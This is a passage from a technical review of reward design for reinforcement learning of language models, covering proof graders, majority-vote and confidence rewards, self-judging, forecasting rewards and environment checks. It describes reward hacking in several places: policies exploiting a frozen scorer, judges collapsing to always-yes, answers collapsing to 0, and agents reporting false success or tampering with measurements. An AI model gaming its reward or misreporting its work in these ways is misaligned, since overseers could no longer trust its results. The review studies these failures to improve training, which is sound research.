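A single false step can invalidate a long proof, and a formal proof checker can't read ordinary prose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to grade such proofs without a reference solution. The model first lists the problems it finds, then scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has only minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs by the same criteria. The model's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is its score and *s* is the mathematician's.

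A grader can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore trained a second grader, using expert ratings of the first grader's reports, to judge whether the criticisms are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Because the first grader was trained to raise these ratings, they are not independent evidence that its criticisms improved.

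The policy has to write a proof and then grade it. For a correctly formatted sample, its reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where *s* is now the trained grader's score for the proof, *s*′ the policy's own score, and *m* the rating of the policy's self-criticism. The table shows the rewards when *m* is 1.

| Grader's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
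| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy that can't find a proof does better to admit it than to bluff, but a correct proof still earns far more.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became harder for experts to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of new proofs. The first grader examines each proof many times, and the second checks every reported problem. If the second grader confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported problem, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

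Grading a proof repeatedly helps only if the grader has some chance of seeing the flaw. If it has a 20% chance on each reading and the readings are independent, the chance that it misses the flaw 64 times in a row is less than one in a million. But if the grader can't recognise that kind of flaw, it will miss it every time, and the proof will enter the training data as correct.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to expert graders. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. These results also depended on a large search, in which the model wrote many proofs, graded each one 64 times and revised the best.

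In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) applied rubric rewards to a model with only 4 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems, with points for intermediate results, a list of claims that earn no points, and deductions for particular gaps. GPT-OSS-20B then graded the policy's proofs from 0 to 7. Partial credit lets the policy learn before it can complete a proof. With 16 samples per problem, only 2–3% of the selected problems had no successful sample.

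The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style proof problems, and 57% when it could work in several rounds using up to two million tokens per problem. Qu and colleagues had first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so not all of its ability came from the rubric reward.

Nvidia's system for the 2026 IMO shows how accurately such graders score new problems. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one of the system's three models with the DeepSeekMath-V2 reward, without its self-criticism component. Official graders gave the system 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own graders and a separate jury of models both estimated about 32 points, and the whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6.

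Moshkov and colleagues attribute the error to a blind spot that the models share. The discrepancy was small, at two points, but it arose on the only two problems the system failed to solve, where a reliable grade would have been most useful for further training. Adding more judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which found that the errors of nine frontier models overlapped so much that the nine were worth only about two independent judges.

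## Rewards from the model's own agreement and confidence

Some methods take the reward from the policy itself, so they need neither a reference answer nor a separate judge. The reward can be based on whether an answer matches the one the policy gives most often, on the policy's confidence in its output, or on its own evaluation of that output.

### Majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, sample many answers to a question and treat the most common one as if it were the reference answer:

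$$R(a_i)=\mathbf{1}[a_i=\hat a],\qquad \hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a].$$

Suppose 10 of 16 samples answer 12 and the other 6 give the correct answer, 14. Majority voting gives the ten wrong samples a reward of 1 and the six correct ones 0. GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage of +0.77 for each wrong sample and −1.29 for each correct one. A perfect checker would reverse both signs, so on this question the vote pushes the policy toward the wrong answer.

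He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out how the wrong answer spreads. With a KL penalty of weight λ, and if every round of training reached its best possible policy, the share *p* of the most common answer would grow as

$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=e^{k/\lambda}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

If each round doubles the odds of answering 12, the share of samples that give that answer rises from 63% to 77%, 87% and then 93% over three rounds. A real update raises the share by less, but each one makes the next vote more likely to pick 12 again. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under this process the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

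Voting helps when the right answer is already the most common one, even if most samples are wrong. If the right answer is 14 and 5 of 16 samples give it, while the other 11 all differ from each other, the vote picks 14 and training can raise its share from 31% towards 100%. Taking more samples makes the vote more accurate only if the right answer is the policy's most likely one. If the policy gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, a vote of 15 samples is right 79% of the time and a vote of 63 about 95%. If it gives the right answer only 40% of the time and that wrong answer otherwise, the vote of 63 is right only about 5% of the time.

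When Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), only 37% of the initial majority answers were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that the most common answer made up just 16.6% of samples. Most wrong samples therefore differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly earned 0. Even so, when the majority answer is wrong, only wrong samples earn a positive reward, and any correct sample earns 0.

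TTRL trains on the questions of the benchmark itself, without their answers. The table shows single-attempt accuracy before and after.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

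On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored nearly as well as a version trained on the same questions with the true answers. Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model probably often reached the limit before it answered. On the hardest problems, the same model rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

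### Confidence and entropy

A vote needs final answers that a program can compare. A confidence reward needs only the probabilities the policy assigns as it writes. Intuitor, the method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced, rewards what they call self-certainty:

$$r(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

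where *U* gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The reward is zero if the policy has no idea which token comes next, and it grows as the probabilities become more uneven. With a vocabulary of just two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the MATH problems with three different rewards.

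| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Reference answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse on mathematics but clearly better on programming, which was not in the training data. This may be partly because it scores the whole text, which encouraged longer explanations. But confidence also rises when a model just learns the expected format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K because it had at first answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

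Entropy rewards also favour confidence. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and the usual reward is minus its average over the tokens:

$$r(y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

A variant uses the average log probability of the tokens the policy wrote. According to He and colleagues, early work with such rewards reported encouraging gains, but in their own comparison both forms led the policy to repeat itself. Repetition can raise the reward because the reward is an average over tokens. If an answer of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 raises the reward from −0.5 to −0.06. Rewarding the probability of the whole text instead taught the policy to write very little, because that probability shrinks with every added token.

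### What sharpening can and cannot add

Zhao and colleagues credit Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) with analysing self-improvement as sharpening, which means concentrating probability on outputs the model already favours. A vote or a confidence score is computed entirely from the policy's own samples and probabilities, so it contains no outside information about which answer is right. For a single question, such a reward can at best make the policy reliably give an answer it already tends to give.

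He and colleagues tested this by training a small model on one problem at a time, using the log-probability form of the entropy reward. In 22 of 25 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

TTRL trained a policy to do better than its own initial vote. Before training, a vote of 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 66.4% of MATH-500, and after training a single attempt solved 83.4%. This would be impossible if questions did not affect each other, so training on some questions must have changed the answers to others. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to each update summing the gradients from a whole batch of questions. In the paper's measurements, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change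 in its output. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes the policy in the same direction as other wrong votes.

For *B* gradients of typical length *s* and average pairwise alignment ρ, the length of the sum satisfies

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\Big\|^2=Bs^2\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big).$$

Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of about 0.022 between gradients from correct rewards, and almost zero between the errors caused by wrong votes. At that alignment, the sum of the correct gradients in a batch of 256 questions is 41 times as long as a single one. If 30% of the votes are wrong and each error is about as long as a correct gradient, the sum of the errors is only 9 times as long as a single gradient and points in no particular direction.

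The next table compares several rewards on the same samples from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A cosine of 1 means the expected update points in the same direction as it would with correct rewards. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
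| Correct rewards, some flipped by answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, more flipped by answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |

Self-certainty is an inadequate reward because it favours the same kind of response on every question. With a correction for length, its cosine was 0.94 to 0.97 on Qwen models but only 0.76 to 0.79 on two Llama models.

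Even so, a majority vote does not fully replace correct answers as a source of reward. Wilson and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 steps with each reward and tested it on MATH-500. With one attempt per problem, the vote-trained model gained 23.7 points and the model trained on reference answers gained 26.2. When each model's answer was chosen by a vote over 64 attempts, the gains were 2.6 and 9.9 points. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first attempt, as expected from the sharpening argument, but it also corrected some majority answers. Of 66 hard test problems where the untrained model's majority answer was wrong, the vote-trained model's majority answer was right on 13, about three times as many as chance variation would explain.

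### How long the gains last

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicted that voting would keep helping as long as the majority answer remained better than a single sample, and later authors cite it as an early report of collapse. He et al. studied when collapse occurs by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 problems with a majority-vote reward. At first the model did as well as or better than one trained on the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps.

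He and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and voting than with the entropy and probability rewards.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of the end state. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model worked out the mass of sugar in a solution and the maximum speed of a wheel, then gave 0 as its final answer to both. All its samples agreed, so it earned the full reward. Wilson and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is so destructive because answering 0 can earn the reward on any question, so the errors add up across the batch instead of cancelling. Their runs were too short to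 reach this stage, but over nine steps the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than independent errors would.

A policy can still exploit a frozen scorer. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a fixed copy of the starting model, the policy learned by about step 100 to append an easy, already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current policy was the scorer, but Gupta and Joshi note that this run lasted only 150 steps and that self-certainty collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

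Whether the model collapses depends partly on the amount of training data. He and colleagues trained on subsets of different sizes for 600 steps each. The model collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. It improved on other competition problems even after training on 32 problems for which nearly every initial majority answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that the model memorises answers to a small set without changing much overall. This makes voting safer for adapting a model to a small batch of questions than for general training.

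Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority-vote training in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

Models differ widely in how soon they collapse. In one comparison, a Llama base model collapsed by step 40 and a Qwen base model by step 200, while a Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was still stable. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He et al. therefore propose a short majority-vote run as a way to choose a base model with little compute. They say the method needs no labels, although they define collapse by comparing the rewards with the true answers.

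### A policy that marks its own work

A policy can also act as its own judge. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, turn each request into a checklist of *K* yes-or-no criteria, then have the policy judge its own answer *N* times on each one. If *d*<sub>kj</sub> is 1 when verdict *j* on criterion *k* is yes, the reward is

$$s=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}d_{kj}\ge 0.75\Big],\qquad R=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s=1,\\ \beta s & \text{if } s<1,\end{cases}$$

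where β sets the value of partial success.

Because the same parameters write and judge the answers, training can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient. Dash and colleagues call the second outcome "always-yes collapse". They counter it by also training the policy as a judge, on criteria with known labels and on its own recent answers. For the recent answers, a criterion counts as met if at least 75% of the policy's verdicts were yes and as unmet if at most 37.5% were. The method leaves out criteria that fall in between. A penalty lowers the rate of yes verdicts on answers that failed at least one criterion.

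They tested the method on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with conditions that a program can check.

| Source of the reward | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The policy, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The policy, with labelled examples and penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| The same, plus recent answers | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same, with eight verdicts instead of three | 100 | 77.0% |
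| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 500 | 85.0% |
| Program | 500 | 88.9% |

The safeguards produced a gain of about three points, compared with 11 for an outside judge over more steps. They also relied on labelled examples, so the method still uses outside information. The stabilised runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show that the safeguards would still work at step 400, where the unprotected run had collapsed.

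Self-judging should work better when checking is much easier than solving. In a study by He and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model checked its own solutions to Countdown, which only requires confirming that an expression equals the target. Accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Without instruction tuning, the same kind of model improved with only one of two checking prompts.

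### Spurious rewards and the Qwen models

A higher benchmark score after training on a self-generated reward doesn't prove that the reward was informative. In *Spurious Rewards*, even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach it, because its probability would exceed 1. The limit therefore mainly restricts increases for unlikely tokens. Random rewards could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it with mathematics.

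The rival explanation is that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study that proposed this explanation found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark the model could not have seen. Another study calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything. It also found gains in some non-Qwen models, and attributes them to the strength of the model. These studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the cause remains disputed. Memorisation and clipping could also work together, since memorisation alone doesn't explain how a random reward would lead the model to produce the memorised answers.

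This is a problem for much of the research on rewards. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 of which used a Qwen model. They regard as suspect every result with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or the 2024 AIME, including the most striking figures for TTRL. A new reward needs to beat a random one in more than one model family and on problems written after the model was trained.

TTRL partly passes this test. On MATH-500, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 15 points and those of Mistral-Nemo and DeepSeek-Math-7B by 10 each. On the 2024 AIME, Llama gained 5.4 points, Mistral-Nemo lost 0.8 and DeepSeek-Math gained 0.6, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 27.3. Voting therefore seems to help models other than Qwen with problems they can often solve, but there is little sign that it gives them Qwen's large gains on hard ones.

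### Where labels are missing

The best argument for these rewards is that sometimes no other reward is available. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to new and specialised fields, which may have neither labelled data nor a reliable checker. If a model is usually right when its samples agree, a short run on a small set of questions can make it more consistent. But the same paper notes that no formal account exists of when the votes are reliable, and without labels a developer can't easily tell whether a rising reward means progress or collapse.

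Voting also can't score prose proofs or advice, because good answers seldom match word for word, so there is no majority. Confidence rewards don't have this limitation. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding self-certainty raised the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate from 3.7% to 7.1% on AlpacaEval, where a language model grades responses to general requests. Training on reference answers to mathematics problems raised it almost as much, to 6.9%, so the improvement may mostly reflect better instruction following.

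A small amount of outside evidence makes self-generated rewards much more dependable. *JURY-RL* rewards the majority answer only if Lean accepts a proof of it. Gupta and Joshi report that one model averaged 35.40% across nine benchmarks when trained with this reward and 35.56% when trained with rewards based on the true answers. In another study, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

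The outside evidence can be quite weak and still help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives more weight in the vote to answers that pass a tool-based check. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were right, yet the weighted vote beat the plain one in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer that failed the check made the results worse.

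## Results in the world as rewards, and transfer from checkable tasks

Events in the world can also provide the outside evidence needed for a reward. An election forecast can be scored against the result without a judge, and a request to change a hotel booking has succeeded if the hotel's database holds the right entry afterwards. The other way to deal with the shortage of rewards is to train on tasks that can already be scored, mainly in mathematics and code, and hope that the skill carries over to everything else.

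### Rewarding honest probabilities

In forecasting, the policy reads a question about a future event and writes a probability *p* that the event will happen. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is minus the Brier score.

If the evidence supports a probability *q*, the average reward for reporting *p* is

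$$-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2.$$

Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the expected reward is highest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when only the honest probability maximizes the expected score. Many natural rewards lack this property. For example, if the reward were the probability given to the actual outcome, a policy whose evidence supports a probability of 70% would average 0.58 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%.

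*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts overconfidence from right-or-wrong rewards too, because they pay only for accuracy. It describes a simple correction for a model that chooses among fixed options. The model draws option *a* with probability *p*<sub>a</sub> and receives *c*<sub>a</sub> − *p*<sub>a</sub>, where *c*<sub>a</sub> is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The expected policy gradient is then

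$$\sum_a p_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla\log p_a=\sum_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla p_a=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(p_a-c_a)^2,$$

which lowers the Brier score. A right choice that the model made with 90% probability earns only 0.1, while a wrong one costs 0.9.

Questions without a list of options need another adjustment, because otherwise a policy could name an absurd answer, give it a probability of zero and get a perfect score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives a reward of −(1 − *p*)² for a right answer and −1 − *p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the probability the policy assigns to its answer. The policy still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. When it does, an answer with probability *q* of being right gets *q*² − 1 on average, so the policy also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

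### Training on resolved questions

Waiting for new events would take weeks or months, so researchers mostly train on questions that have already resolved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward to train a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. A missing forecast earned −1 in one version and −0.25 in another, the same reward as a forecast of 50%. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), such training improves the Brier score by 5–10%.

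In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained the policy to find its own evidence. They used GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, and 1,028 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket. The policy searched a news archive, read articles and ran calculations before giving a probability for each outcome. It forecast most events as of several dates, which made 3,965 tasks.

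They tested the model on two sets of questions about March to May 2026. The Brier scores below sum over all possible outcomes, so they range from 0 to 2.

| Model | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | Forecast-Dojo: Brier score | FutureX: accuracy | FutureX: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
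| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

Most of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities. When both versions of the model read the same articles, the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 lower. The articles the trained model found lowered the score by only 0.011 to 0.016, but they did so for every model that read them, including two from other companies.

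On Forecast-Dojo, the trained policy still did worse than the crowd. The crowd gave the actual outcome about 1.5 times as much probability as the trained policy did, and about 2.1 times as much as the untrained model did (geometric averages). Letting the policy carry notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because each date had its own reward, so early notes got no credit for being useful later.

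### How GRPO distorts a proper score

A proper scoring rule protects honesty only if the training method preserves the sizes of the rewards. Ye and colleagues show that GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not. All forecasts in a group share the same outcome, so the standard deviation depends on which outcome occurred. In a large group, training behaves as if the probability of outcome *k* were proportional to

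$$\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where *q*<sub>k</sub> is the honest probability and σ<sub>k</sub> is the standard deviation of the rewards when *k* occurs.

If the honest probability of an event is 80% and a policy's forecasts all lie close to that, small differences between forecasts change the reward four times as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens. The heavier loss in the rarer case discourages exaggeration, but dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards removes this difference. The two outcomes then get weights of 0.8/1 and 0.2/4, so training pushes the policy towards 94%. This target rises as the policy's forecasts rise.

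In the experiments, normalisation made forecasts too extreme and worsened their Brier scores, while accuracy hardly changed. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. *Advancing Event Forecasting* also warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and suggests stopping training early.

### Luck, delay and leaked answers

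A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event has a true probability of 70%, an overconfident forecast of 90% scores better than a forecast of 70% in 70% of cases. The 70% forecast has the lower average Brier score, 0.21 against 0.25, but it takes about 84 independent events for that difference to reach two standard errors. More samples on the same event don't help, because they all share its outcome. The 3,965 tasks in *AlphaBet* share outcomes too, and contain only 1,028 independent ones.

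Training on questions that have already resolved avoids the delay but risks leaking the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that the answers may appear in a model's pretraining data and recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. Ye and colleagues chose training events that occurred after GLM-4.5-Air's release and hid all articles published after each forecast's date. Using only events after a model's release limits the supply of training questions, because the pretraining data of newer base models covers more past events. The survey also describes FutureWorld, a system that forecasts open questions and receives its reward once they resolve, which prevents this kind of leak but brings back the delay.

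A model can learn to forecast from past events because a forecast doesn't normally change the event. Advice and decisions do change what follows, so a court record shows how the lawyer's argument fared but not how a different argument would have.

### Checking the final state of an environment

When a model's task is to change something in a computer system, a program can inspect the system afterwards. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a Microsoft sandbox for such tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking support and internal company services. A typical task is to refund part of an order or change a booking under the company's rules. The model talks to a simulated customer, who reveals some facts only when asked. It uses tools to read and change a private copy of the company's databases.

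The reward is the product of all the checks on the result:

$$V=\prod_{i=1}^{m}c_i,\qquad c_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

The model can take any steps to reach the right state, but the reward is zero if any check fails, for example if the model refunds the right customer but also changes someone else's order. Checking the final state is stricter than reading the model's final message, since a model can report success after updating the wrong record.

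With this reward and GRPO, Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate on 507 tasks rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. It gained 14.5 points in banking support but only 3.9 in retail, where it had started higher. The untrained model was well placed to learn because more than three-quarters of the tasks produced both successes and failures for GRPO to compare. In 20 attempts per task, it succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks and every time on only 10.9%. A 9-billion-parameter model rose from 5.7% to 13.3%. Its success rate in retail doubled to 41.9%, but it stayed below 5% in the three areas where it had almost never succeeded.

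These rewards also have gaps. Only 30 of the 507 tasks check what the model tells the customer, and the simulated customers are cooperative and never change their minds. A check on the final state can also miss a harmful change that the model later reverses. *Learning What to Change* (2026), which trains tutoring agents, records the state of the workspace after every tool call to catch such changes. A judge also grades the teaching, but an attempt earns that part of the reward only if it passes the workspace checks. Yang and colleagues point out that, for environment rewards in general, people still have to build the environment and decide what counts as the right state.

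### The need for cheap repetition

Both Thinkingbox and the tutoring agents start every attempt from a copy of the same situation. In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this matters as much as being able to check the result. He calls a domain "grindable" if a model can make many parallel attempts in a simulator that behaves the same way each time.

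His main example is computer use. Checking whether a model has ordered the right item from a shop is easy, yet models improved more slowly at computer use than at coding. A thousand copies of a model can work on a thousand copies of a code repository, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitation websites, though Patel says this takes a lot of labour. Even without such blocks, each attempt takes more time and computing power on a desktop than in a text problem. *ENVS* (2026), a method for collecting successful attempts at desktop tasks, runs every branch of its search on a live virtual machine, with real clicks and waiting times, so it strictly limits the number of branches.

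Computer use has improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop tasks, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't contradict Patel, who expected rapid progress once models could write convincing copies of applications themselves.

His argument is stronger for building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. Results take months or years, and nobody can replay the same situation a thousand times with small changes to learn which decision mattered. But the argument depends on models needing that many attempts. People learn these skills from far fewer, and the argument would be weaker if models could be trained to learn as much from each attempt as people do.

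Real-world rewards already work where one kind of result recurs constantly. Patel gives the example of Cursor's code-completion model, which learns from whether programmers accept its suggested edits and handles more than 400 million requests a day. For rarer kinds of work, he favours methods that need no reward for each task. In one, a model works with a user for a long session, and training then teaches the original model to match the experienced model's predictions. The user might still have to approve the session first, and the method can only pass on what the model learned during it.

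### Reality-settled rewards

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, propose a way to combine quick rewards with results that arrive slowly. The policy would write its reasoning as claims with probabilities. A second model would predict whether each claim is true and supply an immediate reward. When real results arrived, they would be used to correct the second model, and a proper scoring rule would grade the policy's claims against them.

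Their case for this starts with a formula for the cost of an imperfect scorer. Someone draws *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let *P* be an answer's score and *G* its true quality, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with correlation ρ. If they follow a joint normal distribution, then *G* equals ρ*P* plus noise that is independent of the score. Choosing the highest score doesn't select for that noise, so the expected quality of the chosen answer is

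$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\rho\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i P_i\Big]\approx\rho\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

A perfect scorer has ρ = 1. To match its result with *N* answers, an imperfect one needs *N*′ answers, where ρ√(2 ln *N*′) = √(2 ln *N*), which gives

$$N'=N^{1/\rho^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, matching a perfect choice among 16 answers would take 16⁴ = 65,536.

The formula fails even when its normality assumption holds, because the approximation is accurate only for extremely large *N*. In simulations of this example, the imperfect scorer needed fewer than 3,000 answers. An exact calculation for finite *N* came within 3.4% of the simulated figures.

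The formula's assumption that noise is independent is a bigger problem. Independent noise reduces the gain from selection but never makes the chosen answers worse, so the formula can't produce the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed in over-optimisation. In a test with synthetic programs, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of a perfect scorer's result with 4,096 candidates, probably because it had errors that selection could exploit. Language-model judges of real code, with a correlation of only 0.12, achieved 74% with 32 candidates. The 74% is not quite comparable with the formula's predictions, because it includes the quality of an average answer, while the formula describes only the gain over that average.

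Reddy M and Karmakar fixed their predictions in advance and report these failures themselves. They then replaced ordinary correlation with a rank-based measure, which predicted the judges' results with a median error of 4% but was off by about 14 percentage points on the synthetic programs. Both versions apply to choosing among finished answers, not to training a policy.

They tested training separately, using GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote short Python programs. A deliberately simple reward model scored the programs based on their surface features. In two of the runs, they updated it every 25 steps with new labels for 10% of the recent samples.

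| Source of reward | Reward model's score at the end | Score from running the tests at the end | Best test score during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Updated with a judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Updated with test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results directly | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

A small stream of real results prevented most of the collapse and helped more than the same number of labels from a judge, but each figure comes from one random seed. Even the run rewarded directly by the tests ended a third below its best score, so the reward model can't have caused the whole decline in the other runs. A planned warning signal, based on the gap between the reward model's predictions and the test results, had almost no correlation with reward hacking (rank correlation 0.06).

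"Reality" in these experiments meant running unit tests, which give an answer at once, so we don't know whether the method would work with results that arrive months later. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest automated biology laboratories as one place to try it, where an experiment would settle the policy's claims. They argue that reality can only be predicted, not gamed, but they also note that a policy could get around this by interfering with the measurement, delaying the result, making only easy claims or acting to make its own predictions come true.

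### The case for transfer

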